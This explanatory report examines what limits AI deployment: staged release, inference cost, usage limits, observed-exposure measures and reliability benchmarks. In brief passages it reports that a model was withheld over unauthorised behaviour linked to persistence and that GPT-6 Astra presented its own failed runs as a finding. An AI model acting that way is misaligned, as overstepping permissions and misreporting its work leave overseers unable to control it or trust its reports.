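# What limits the deployment of capable AI systems: capability, inference cost or staged release

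## What has to happen before a capable model is in use?

Deploying an AI model means putting it to real use, whether inside the company that built it or among outside customers. Most of the models discussed here are large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text to write prose and computer code. They can also work as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Much of the evidence on deployment comes from two American developers: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it.

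People use capable AI models for much less than the models appear able to do, and ordinary customers often cannot buy the strongest ones. One explanation is that the models are still not good enough. They may lack the capability for a task, meaning that they cannot do it even with good instructions, tools and enough computing, or they may be unreliable, succeeding on one try and failing on the next. Another explanation is that the computing is too expensive or too scarce. A third is that developers, and lately governments, choose to release strong models slowly or to only a few users. A fourth, less technical explanation is that organisations are slow to change how they work.

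### From training to use

Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters. To use the model, someone has to run these parameters on specialised chips, which is called inference. A language model produces its answer one token at a time (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025, *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*). A token is roughly a short word or part of one, and providers count and price both input and output in tokens. Every answer therefore uses some computing, and longer answers use more.

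Internal deployment normally comes first. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, where it is already used for real work. Developers often relax a public model's safeguards for employees, including the classifiers, refusals and monitoring that block dangerous uses. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let a model read private code or start training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on governing internal deployment, predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that build them, and that companies may limit outside release for competitive gain.

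Even OpenAI's staff get a new model only after a safety review. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research in sealed-off environments, internal deployment, external deployment), with a review before each move. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways OpenAI's tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

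Selected partners usually get access next. In a staged release, the developer opens a model to successively wider groups, with checks between the stages. OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on June 26, 2026, but at the US government's request it offered them only to partners the government had approved, initially 20, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US*. General availability, when any ordinary customer can buy access, followed 13 days later, on July 9, as the Japanese outlet Mynavi News reported in *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」一般提供開始* (2026).

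Whether a model is released to the public can depend more on its safeguards than on the model itself. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Fable 5 went on public sale on June 9, while Mythos 5, which has some of the safeguards lifted, is available only to approved organisations. Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 when it did because it had become more confident in its safeguards. These block replies in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity, and in most such cases a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Security researchers may therefore be unable to use the stronger model for some of their work, even though it is on general sale.

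Open-weight models reach users in fewer steps. The developer publishes the parameters, and anyone with the hardware can run the model. After that, the developer can't control any later stages of release and has no practical way to recall the model. Users have to find their own computing power.

A provider that runs models for users needs serving capacity, which is the computing available for that work. Demand can quickly outgrow that capacity. The policy researcher Lennart Heim pointed out in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that ten times as many people using AI ten times as heavily need close to 100 times the computing. A provider that runs short can raise its prices or impose usage limits, which cap how much a customer may use a model in a given period. Heim's impression was that companies currently prefer usage limits, so that everybody gets some access.

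Then people have to adopt the model. A person with a task has to think of using it, give it the right files, check its output and have an employer who allows this. Staged release limits deployment between training and general availability, and cost and capacity limit it after that. Capability and reliability matter mostly at the end, when a user decides whether the results are good enough.

### Three differences that are easy to confuse

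Some models are trained but not released to the public. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the words of its head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar". The gain in capability made release harder, because the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Ordinary customers cannot get models withheld in this way, even if they are willing to pay more.

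Other models are **released but rationed or costly**. Fable 5 went on sale at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned from the start to remove it from monthly subscriptions after two weeks and restore it once capacity was sufficient. The cut-off then moved several times. Infobae's *Anthropic limita el acceso a Claude Fable 5* (2026) gave the date as July 13, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 access plans change from July 20* gave it as July 20. Under the July 20 terms, subscribers on the more expensive plans kept Fable 5 with a 50% usage limit. Those on the cheaper plans had to pay by the token after a one-time $100 credit, which buys at most two million output tokens, enough for a lot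 of chat but not much work by an agent.

Finally, some models are **on sale but unused**, or used only for small jobs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) offers one reason. It argues that the first AI products to spread widely were those whose output a person can check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. A forty-page analysis takes much longer to check. The paper is theoretical and this pattern is part of its motivation, so it is better read as a hypothesis about why models go unused than as a measurement.

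Solving one of these problems does little to solve the others. Building more data centres would not have led to the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and abolishing safety reviews would not get a law firm to use an assistant it already pays for.

### How to tell which limit is binding

A limit is binding if loosening it alone would increase use. One can test this by finding a time when only that limit loosened or tightened and checking whether use changed. For example, if the price of a model halves and customers give it more tasks, price was binding for those tasks, but if they don't, something else was limiting their use.

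The effects of tightening access need more careful interpretation. On June 12, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. Public use of Fable 5 necessarily stopped, but that does not show that restricted access had been limiting use before the suspension. A small tightening, such as a slightly lower usage cap, is more informative because customers may either pay to get around it or never notice it.

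A null result can also mislead, because two limits may hold at once. If a provider opens a model to everybody but has no spare chips to run it on, use will hardly rise, and an observer might conclude that the access restriction had never mattered.

In practice, the limits are hard to separate because they rarely change one at a time. When Fable 5 came back on July 1, it had a new classifier that blocked the technique that had alarmed the government in more than 99% of cases, and most subscribers could now use no more than half of their weekly allowance on the model. Eight days later GPT-5.6 went on general sale, and OpenAI claimed that its top version, Sol, could match Fable 5 at a third of the cost. According to the Indian Express, this and new Chinese open-weight models had probably pushed Anthropic into softer terms than it first planned. A comparison of Fable 5's use in early June and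 late July therefore reflects all of these changes together.

The wider release of GPT-5.6 is a cleaner test because the models stayed the same and the main change was who could buy them. But on the same day OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, which will account for some of the new use.

### When is a task worth handing to a model?

For a single task the limits meet in one sum. The net value of letting a model attempt it is

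net value = pV − c − h − (1 − p)L

where p is the chance of success, V the value of a success, c the inference cost, h the cost of checking the result and L the loss from a failure. If the net value is above zero, the task is worth handing over. V has to be counted against what would happen otherwise. If a competent person would do the job for $50, a success saves $50, however brilliant the work.

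Two hypothetical cases show how much the sum can vary. In the first, a firm uses a model to draft a market report. In the second, it uses a model to label a customer's message by topic, where nobody checks the label and a wrong one does no harm.

| | Market report (invented) | Message label (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a success, V | $50 | $0.05 |
| Chance of success, p | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Inference cost, c | $3 | $0.04 |
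| Cost of checking, h | $10 | none |
| Loss from a failure, L | $40 | none |
| **Net value** | **$19** | **$0.0075** |
| Net value if c halves | $20.50 | $0.0275 |
| Net value if p rises | $32.50 (p = 0.95) | $0.01 (p = 1) |

Halving the inference cost adds $1.50 to the value of the report, while raising the success rate to 0.95 adds $13.50. Each extra percentage point of success is worth 90 cents because it gains 1% of the $50 and avoids 1% of the $40 loss. For the label, halving the cost adds two cents, while a perfect success rate would add only a quarter of a cent.

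Neither capability nor inference cost prevents deployment in the table, because both tasks already have a positive net value. One of them does in slightly less favorable versions of the tasks. If the success rate on the report is 0.55, its net value is −$3.50. Halving the inference cost still leaves it at −$2, but raising the success rate to 0.70 instead brings it to $10, and the firm starts using the model. If a label is worth only three cents, its net value is −$0.0115. Even perfect reliability would leave that negative, but halving the inference cost would make it positive. The binding limit therefore depends on the task, and a single answer for AI in general is unlikely to be right.

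*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule. It divides the cost of one attempt by the success rate to get the expected cost of one correct answer, since a model that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p tries on average. When checking is free and failures are harmless, a task breaks even if its value equals this expected cost, which is about 4.2 cents for the invented label. If the success rate is zero, the expected cost is infinite, and cutting the price of an attempt doesn't help.

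Zellinger and Thomson also put a dollar price on mistakes and waiting. From malpractice payouts, they estimate that a wrong diagnosis costs about $333, which leaves out most of the harm to the patient. They compared ordinary models on hard mathematics questions with reasoning models, which cost more because they write out long working before they answer. If waiting cost nothing, reasoning models were the better value once a mistake cost more than one cent. With waiting priced at $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $10. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that accuracy usually outweighs inference cost in meaningful work. That seems right for single questions like theirs, but an agent that runs for hours can use so many more tokens on one task that the inference cost is no longer small.

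Catalini and colleagues would look at the cost of checking instead. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls rapidly as computing improves, while the cost of checking the result stays tied to human time. In the invented report, halving the checking cost adds $5, more than three times the gain from halving the inference cost.

### How the limits affect one another

The terms of the rule are not independent, because spending more on inference can improve results. GPT-5.6 Sol has a "max" mode that reasons for longer and an "ultra" mode that by default sets four agents to work together on a problem. For the market report, an extra $9 of inference is worth paying if it raises the success rate by more than ten points. For the message label, even one extra cent would cost more than any improvement could be worth. A model that seems too unreliable for a job may therefore be limited by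 cost, because it could do the job well enough but only at a price that nobody would pay.

Using more computation to get more accurate answers is not always worth the cost. Erol and colleagues tested two common ways of doing this with models from 2024 and early 2025: taking the majority answer from several attempts, and having a model revise its own work. Neither brought much economic benefit, and most of the fall in the cost of a correct answer came from better models.

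Release decisions also depend on computing capacity. A preview for 20 partners needs far fewer chips than a public launch, so a developer might limit a release for commercial reasons, because it is short of chips, or for safety, and outsiders may struggle to tell which. Research, safety testing and serving customers all use the same hardware. Heim cited reports that about 60% of companies' computing went to research and development, leaving the rest for serving users. Safety testing probably takes only a small part of the total. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 chip-hours on automated searches for ways around its safeguards, according to *OpenAI confirms GPT-5.6 rollout after delay* (Arora, 2026). That is about what 80 Nvidia A100s, the older chip used in the count, could do in a year, while training one leading model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks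 or months.

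## How much of what AI can do is it used for?

Language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, but people's use of Claude at work covers only 33%. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) compare these figures in *Labor market impacts of AI*, written for Anthropic, and call the lower one "observed exposure". OpenAI calls this kind of shortfall a "capability overhang", the difference between what available models can do and what people get from them. Both percentages depend heavily on how the researchers chose to count.

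### How observed exposure works

The method starts from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks making up about 800 occupations. Massenkoff and McCrory took scores for whether a language model could help with each task from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate the tasks. The score, called β, is 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. It is 0.5 if the model would need extra software built around it to do that, and 0 if it couldn't even with that software.

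Then comes actual use. Anthropic takes samples of anonymised Claude conversations, and of requests that companies' own software sends to Claude through its programming interface (API), and matches them to O\*NET tasks. Massenkoff and McCrory used samples from August and November 2025. As Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, set out the rule, a task counts only if it turns up at least 100 times in work-related use, about 0.0025% of the traffic, and has a β of at least 0.5. A task that passes gets a weight between 0.5 and 1. The weight is 1 if people hand the whole task to Claude, and 0.5 if they only work through it with Claude's help. So for each job

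observed exposure = sum of (share of working time × weight), over the tasks that pass both tests

Here is an invented job, a clerk at a mail-order company:

| Task (invented) | Share of time | β | Work uses found | Kind of use | Weight | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to customers | 40% | 1 | 5,000 | Assisted | 0.5 | 20 points |
| Enter invoices into the accounts | 20% | 0.5 | 900 | Automated | 1 | 20 points |
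| Approve refunds | 25% | 1 | 30 | Too rare to count | 0 | 0 |
| Pack parcels | 15% | 0 | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |

The clerk's observed exposure is 40%, while tasks that a model could speed up take 85% of the clerk's time. Refunds account for 25 points of the 45-point gap because Claude is hardly used for them. Letters account for the other 20 because people already write them with Claude, but assisted use gets only half weight. If a model could help with every task in a job and everybody doing that job used Claude as an assistant all day, observed exposure would still be only 50%.

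### What Massenkoff and McCrory found

Office and administrative work has a theoretical figure of 90%, nearly as high as computing. Among individual occupations, computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers are at 67%. Cooks, lifeguards and bartenders are among the 30% of workers whose jobs have zero observed exposure.

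About 97% of the Claude use in Anthropic's reports fell on tasks with a β of 0.5 or 1, and 68% on tasks with a β of 1. So people seldom use Claude for things that the 2023 ratings ruled out. It does not follow that they use it for most of what the ratings ruled in. In a test sample of 3,391 tasks that Mouchel and colleagues set aside, 1,863 had a β of at least 0.5, and only 257 of those had enough use to count, about one in seven. (This gives a rare task the same importance as a daily one, which is partly why it looks so much worse than the 33% for computing.)

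One unused task, "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies", has a β of 1. Massenkoff and McCrory think the rating is right, but they have not seen Claude do the task. Drafting the text is probably the easy part. Someone authorized to prescribe still has to approve the refill, and the approval has to reach the pharmacy's system.

Massenkoff and McCrory suggest that use might fall short in general because of model limitations, legal constraints, the need for specific software, human checking and "other hurdles". They don't mention price, scarce computing or restricted release, though "other hurdles" could include them. These are only possibilities, as they don't try to measure how much each one matters.

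### Which way the flaws push

β is about speed. A task with a β of 1 may still take a person half as long as before, so the 94% is a poor guide to what models can do on their own. Anyone who reads it that way will think the gap is larger than it is.

The 94% also probably counts tasks with a β of 0.5 in full, since Massenkoff and McCrory describe it as the share of tasks that models could theoretically perform. An average of β could reach 94% only if at least 88% of the work scored 1, and across all occupations just 13.5% of tasks do. Counting the half-scored tasks in full matters because they make up another 41.4% of tasks, and the software they need may not exist. Mouchel and colleagues counted the Americans in occupations with an average score above 0.5, and found 5.5 million if half-scored tasks get no credit, 36.2 million with the usual half credit, and 74.1 million with full credit.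 They argue that no data can settle how much credit is right, because it depends on how far one wants to count unrealised potential.

The age of the ratings, by contrast, should make the gap look too small. In 2023 the raters had to imagine a model that could read no more than 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing about recent events. Current models can do far more, so β should understate what is feasible. The old ratings also slightly understate use, because a task that scored 0 in 2023 never counts as covered, however often people now use Claude for it.

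Mouchel and colleagues checked this by having seven open-weight models rate the tasks again. When the instructions described a 2026 agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office programs, the average score rose from 0.348 to 0.465. But it fell to 0.311 when the models also received news and research passages, a description of working conditions in the job, and an instruction to find the part of each task that takes most of the time. The 2023 ratings seem to have underestimated the models but overestimated how much of a real task they speed up. The raters are fairly small models, each able to run on a single chip, so their exact scores deserve some caution.

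The data also come from only one provider, so a lawyer who uses a specialist legal service, or an office that has standardised on Microsoft's Copilot, appears as not using AI. Anthropic's November 2025 sample of chats covered its Free, Pro and Max plans, so it also missed employees chatting through company accounts. These omissions understate use and exaggerate the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for, probably by a lot in some occupations.

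Chats can also be matched to the wrong tasks, because the classifier reads the conversation but usually doesn't know the user's occupation. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that more than 15% of ChatGPT messages were assigned to "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that include this task. Most people edit as part of something else, such as preparing a report or a contract. Use that belongs to specialised tasks is therefore counted under generic labels, and more of those specialised tasks fall below the threshold of 100. Bick and colleagues say that measures such as Massenkoff and McCrory's are likely to be inaccurate for this reason. However, the Claude data they tested came from an early 2025 release, and Massenkoff and McCrory split the counts between tasks with very similar wording.

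The threshold exaggerates use. A task with 100 uses counts as much as one with 100,000, so a job can have high coverage when hardly anybody in it uses AI. Bick and colleagues surveyed workers directly and found that 81% of programmers use generative AI at work, which is roughly in line with the 75% of programmers' work that counts as covered. But only 27% of data entry keyers use it, although 67% of their work counts as covered. Customer service representatives have the second-highest observed exposure of any occupation, and 30% of them use generative AI. Both measures may be right about customer service, because Massenkoff and McCrory increasingly see its main tasks in API traffic, where a company's software can answer customers without any representative using Claude.

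More of these flaws widen the gap between 94% and 33% than narrow it, but nobody has estimated the size of all of them, so there are no corrected figures. The ranking of occupations is more robust. It hardly changed when Massenkoff and McCrory made the same choices in many different ways.

### Adding success rates

Observed exposure counts a task as covered whether or not Claude did it well. Two months earlier, Anthropic's regular report on Claude use had included a measure that accounts for success. In the January 2026 edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) calculate "effective AI coverage", the percentage of a worker's day that Claude could perform successfully. They multiply Claude's success rate on each task by the task's share of working time, allowing for how often the task comes up.

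The January report found that 49% of jobs had some AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% in earlier work. Some of this increase is automatic, because the newer figure combines several reports and counts any task that appeared in at least one of them. Effective coverage, which accounts for the time each task takes and Claude's success rate, changes which jobs appear most affected. Claude covers only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but their effective coverage is among the highest of any job because one of those tasks, entering data from source documents, takes up most of their time and has a high success rate. Microbiologists have lower effective coverage than their task count suggests, because Claude covers half of their tasks but none of the laboratory work that fills most of their day.

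Radiologists also move up, because Claude does well at interpreting diagnostic images and writing reports on them. But a chat that the classifier labels as image interpretation might come from a patient asking about a scan.

Claude succeeds less often on longer tasks. In API traffic, its success rate was around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% for those of five hours or more. The rate fell much more slowly in chats, where the user can correct Claude along the way. Claude itself judged whether each transcript was a success. The data predate Claude Opus 4.5, so current models should do better. When Appel and colleagues discounted the time savings by these success rates, their estimate of AI's contribution to US productivity growth fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 using chats and 1.0 using API traffic.

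People also don't usually bring Claude tasks they expect it to fail at, as Appel and colleagues point out. Because of this selection effect, the success rates are probably higher than Claude would get on the tasks people leave out, so one cannot apply the 60% to the unused part of the 94%.

### What changed with agents

By June 2026 much of the use had moved from chat to agents, mainly Claude Code for programming and Cowork for office work. Anthropic's Economic Index for that month covers both. Around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations were personal on weekdays and nearly half at weekends. Observed exposure excludes these personal conversations. Among the work conversations, 20% produced a document or report, 9% an explanation and 7% a draft email.

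People delegate more in Claude Code than in the other products. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how much Claude decides by itself, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task. When the task was writing a blog post, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

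Better models do not fully explain this. Opus, then Anthropic's most capable line, ran 54% of Claude Code sessions and only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations, but among sessions that used the mid-range Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Some of that gap must reflect the kind of person who chooses Claude Code. Even so, it suggests that the product around a model affects how much work people give it. Moving a task from chat to Claude Code could raise its weight in observed exposure from 0.5 towards 1 with no change in the model.

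The 10% figure also means that most chat users weren't using the strongest models available. They may have been saving money, avoiding usage limits or staying with the default.

More valuable work used more computing. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those about tasks from the worst-paid third. The value V and cost c in the rule for handing over a task therefore tend to rise together, so a high inference cost doesn't by itself show that a task isn't worth handing over.

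Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 of its users on how much of their work AI could do alone, and their answers fell between observed exposure and the theoretical figure.

### Do other sources show the same pattern?

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a similar study by Microsoft researchers, matched 200,000 Copilot conversations from January to September 2024 to work activities and scored each occupation for how well AI applies to it. The scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the 2023 ratings, so the ratings predict fairly well which occupations use AI, and not only among Claude's customers. The correlation doesn't measure how far use falls short of what AI can do, because two measures can rank jobs in the same order at very different levels.

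The survey by Bick and colleagues is better for that because it includes people who use no AI. It covered about 5,000 Americans in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important tasks for their occupation, ticked the ones they did, and said which of those they regularly used generative AI for. In May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33% in August 2024 according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, which published the study. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because people may not notice AI that is built into other software.

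Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". In about 40% of tasks, more than a fifth of the workers who do the task use AI for it, but more than half do so in only 2.8% of tasks. The highest rate was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information.

β accounts for 40% of the differences in adoption between occupations and 34% of those between tasks. The biggest misses are in clerical work. Going by their exposure, 54% of receptionists and information clerks should be using AI, and 8% are. Bick and colleagues suspect that modest technical skills, rules about confidential data and standardised procedures hold these workers back, though they did not test this. There are surprises in the other direction as well, such as construction equipment operators, 61% of whom reported using AI when their exposure predicted 20%. Some occupations in the survey have as few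 as 20 respondents, so that one may be a fluke.

### What can the gap say about its cause?

A task's absence from Anthropic's logs shows little by itself about what limits deployment, because the logs would look the same whatever the cause. A hypothetical clerk might not use Claude to approve refunds because the model approves too many false claims, or because checking its decisions takes as long as making them. The company may keep hitting its usage limit, or may never have connected Claude to the refund system. A manager may have forbidden it, or the clerk may be using ChatGPT instead.

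β describes what a model could do in early 2023, and better models have been on general sale for years at much lower prices. So if a task really has a β of 1, developers' decisions to hold back Mythos Preview or GPT-6.1 Astra cannot explain why AI isn't used for it, and inference cost is an unlikely explanation too. But if the ratings are wrong, and the task needs a much stronger model than GPT-4's ratings implied or an agent working for hours, price and access could matter.

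Bick and colleagues found that the task explains 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. The task and the individual worker together explain 44%, and age, sex, race and education account for very little of the increase. Two people who do the same task can generally buy the same models at the same prices, so a general shortage of capability or computing can't explain why only one of them uses AI. The likelier reasons are their skills, habits and employers. Tasks with the same label can still be harder in one workplace than in another, and some employers pay for better tools. Even so, this is decent evidence that people and organisations limit the everyday use of AI. It is much weaker evidence about long, autonomous work, which few of the workers surveyed are likely to have tried to delegate to AI.

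Even if the measured gap shrank, the real one might be growing, because β stays fixed at its 2023 values. Observed exposure can catch up with β as people adopt AI for tasks that were already feasible then, while models may be learning new tasks faster than people start using them for those tasks.

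## Are the models reliable enough for the work they are not yet doing?

AI models may not yet be doing some tasks because they still fail at them too often. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, mostly measure the best a model can do. An employer cares more about how often it will get an ordinary job right, and what happens when it doesn't. A model that sets records in mathematics can therefore still be too unreliable to process invoices.

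### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to finish a job, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, so that success at one makes success at the next no more likely, the whole job succeeds about 67% of the time. Over 50 steps the figure is about 36%. For n steps that each succeed with probability s,

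chance that the whole job succeeds = sⁿ

| Success rate per step | 20 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.6% | 92% | 82% | 45% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 82% |

Few people would notice the difference between 98% and 99.9% reliability in a chat. But over a 200-step task, an agent that is 98% reliable at each step will almost never finish, while one that is 99.9% reliable usually will.

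Real steps are rarely independent, though. An agent can detect and repair its own errors, as a programming agent does when it tries again after its code crashes. If it repairs four mistakes out of five, its effective success rate per step rises from 98% to 99.6%, and a 50-step job succeeds 82% of the time instead of 36%.

An error that the agent doesn't notice may be worse than the arithmetic suggests, because later steps build on it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had GPT-6 Astra carry out on other models. GPT-6 Astra gave those models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated the failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

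Failures also cluster on particular tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success at every attempt, it would have got five in a row right on only 3% of the tasks. A firm that can find out which tasks the model always gets right can give it those, even though its average success rate is poor.

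### Getting easy questions right every time

Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a benchmark of consistency on easy questions. Its 544 elementary prompts, some with images, include naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in the technical report *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Five independent tries at 97% each would also give 86%, so the size of the drop is not surprising.

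Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so models should do better on everyday questions than these scores suggest. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The result is therefore more worrying for an agent that has to read screens or technical drawings than for one that drafts letters.

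Consistency is also a problem in office work. AA-AnalystAgent, a test from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, consists of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That would imply a success rate of about 91% on a single attempt if every question were equally hard, but only 62.5% if the model always got the same questions right and the same ones wrong. The true rate is presumably somewhere between. Which figure is closer matters to a finance department, because running the model several times and comparing the answers will expose random mistakes but may not expose one it makes every time.

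### How long a task can a model finish?

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to do it, not how long the model takes. It runs each model on a large set of tasks, fits a curve to the successes and failures, and uses the curve to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 50% or 80% of the time.

The tasks a model can complete are much shorter if it must succeed more reliably. In August 2025 METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes with 50% success, but only 25 minutes with 80% success. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compares these figures with those of earlier models. By early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours at 50%, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), but little more than an hour at 80%. METR does not publish a figure for 99%, because measuring it would take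 many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could change the result. As a rough illustration, extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives about half a minute.

In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results: models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. METR's headline figures are normally for tasks that models complete 50% of the time. If this one is too, and the ratio between the task lengths at 50% and 80% success is similar to that for GPT-5 or Opus 4.6, the length at 80% would be between three and seven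 hours.

These lengths don't translate directly into weeks of ordinary work. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, so someone who already knows it would often finish sooner. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when graders looked at the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the then-current task set as nearly saturated, and METR later marked any figure from it above 16 hours as unreliable. The new set adds longer tasks, but their human times are estimates.

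Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models are less reliable inside real companies. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of real tasks that its models complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

### How well do models do whole pieces of work?

Epoch's researchers gave six models 11 tasks from the organisation's usual work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). They graded the output by the standards they apply to employees. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected any of this work or asked for revisions if a person had submitted it. The models were better at clearly defined work, such as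 coding and data analysis, than at tasks that need judgement. For example, Fable 5.1 cluttered a chart with too much information, even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which makes them poor at finding their own mistakes.

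Epoch is one small research organisation, so its tasks aren't typical of office work. The study also leaves out some progress by design. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and models will keep failing a benchmark for longer if its easiest tasks are removed.

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 real freelance projects, from architecture and animation to data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

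In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). By the following summer Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, about twice the score of Opus 4.8 and more than twice that of GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. An earlier figure of 16.1% covered only 218 projects because the US export controls interrupted the test. Models newer than Fable 5 would presumably do better.

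The failures occurred despite a good set-up. Each agent had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending them back for changes. This helped, because agents tend to overrate their own work. Even so, Fable 5's model of an engagement ring looked much better than earlier attempts but had crude prongs on closer inspection.

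Success on these projects did not fall as human completion time rose, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors simply accumulate over steps. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Estimating success from the number of steps is therefore more useful for comparing a short programming job with a long one than for predicting which jobs across the economy a model can do.

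Results on OpenAI's GDPval are much more favourable. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, and experienced professionals compare the model's work with a human's without knowing which is which. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the human in 70.9% of comparisons, while the same model scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval consists largely of documents, slides and spreadsheets, and its tasks include the background the model needs. The Remote Labor Index has far more video, audio and 3D design. I would not average the two results, because they describe different kinds of work. IBTimes UK reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, which has longer assignments in consulting, finance and design.

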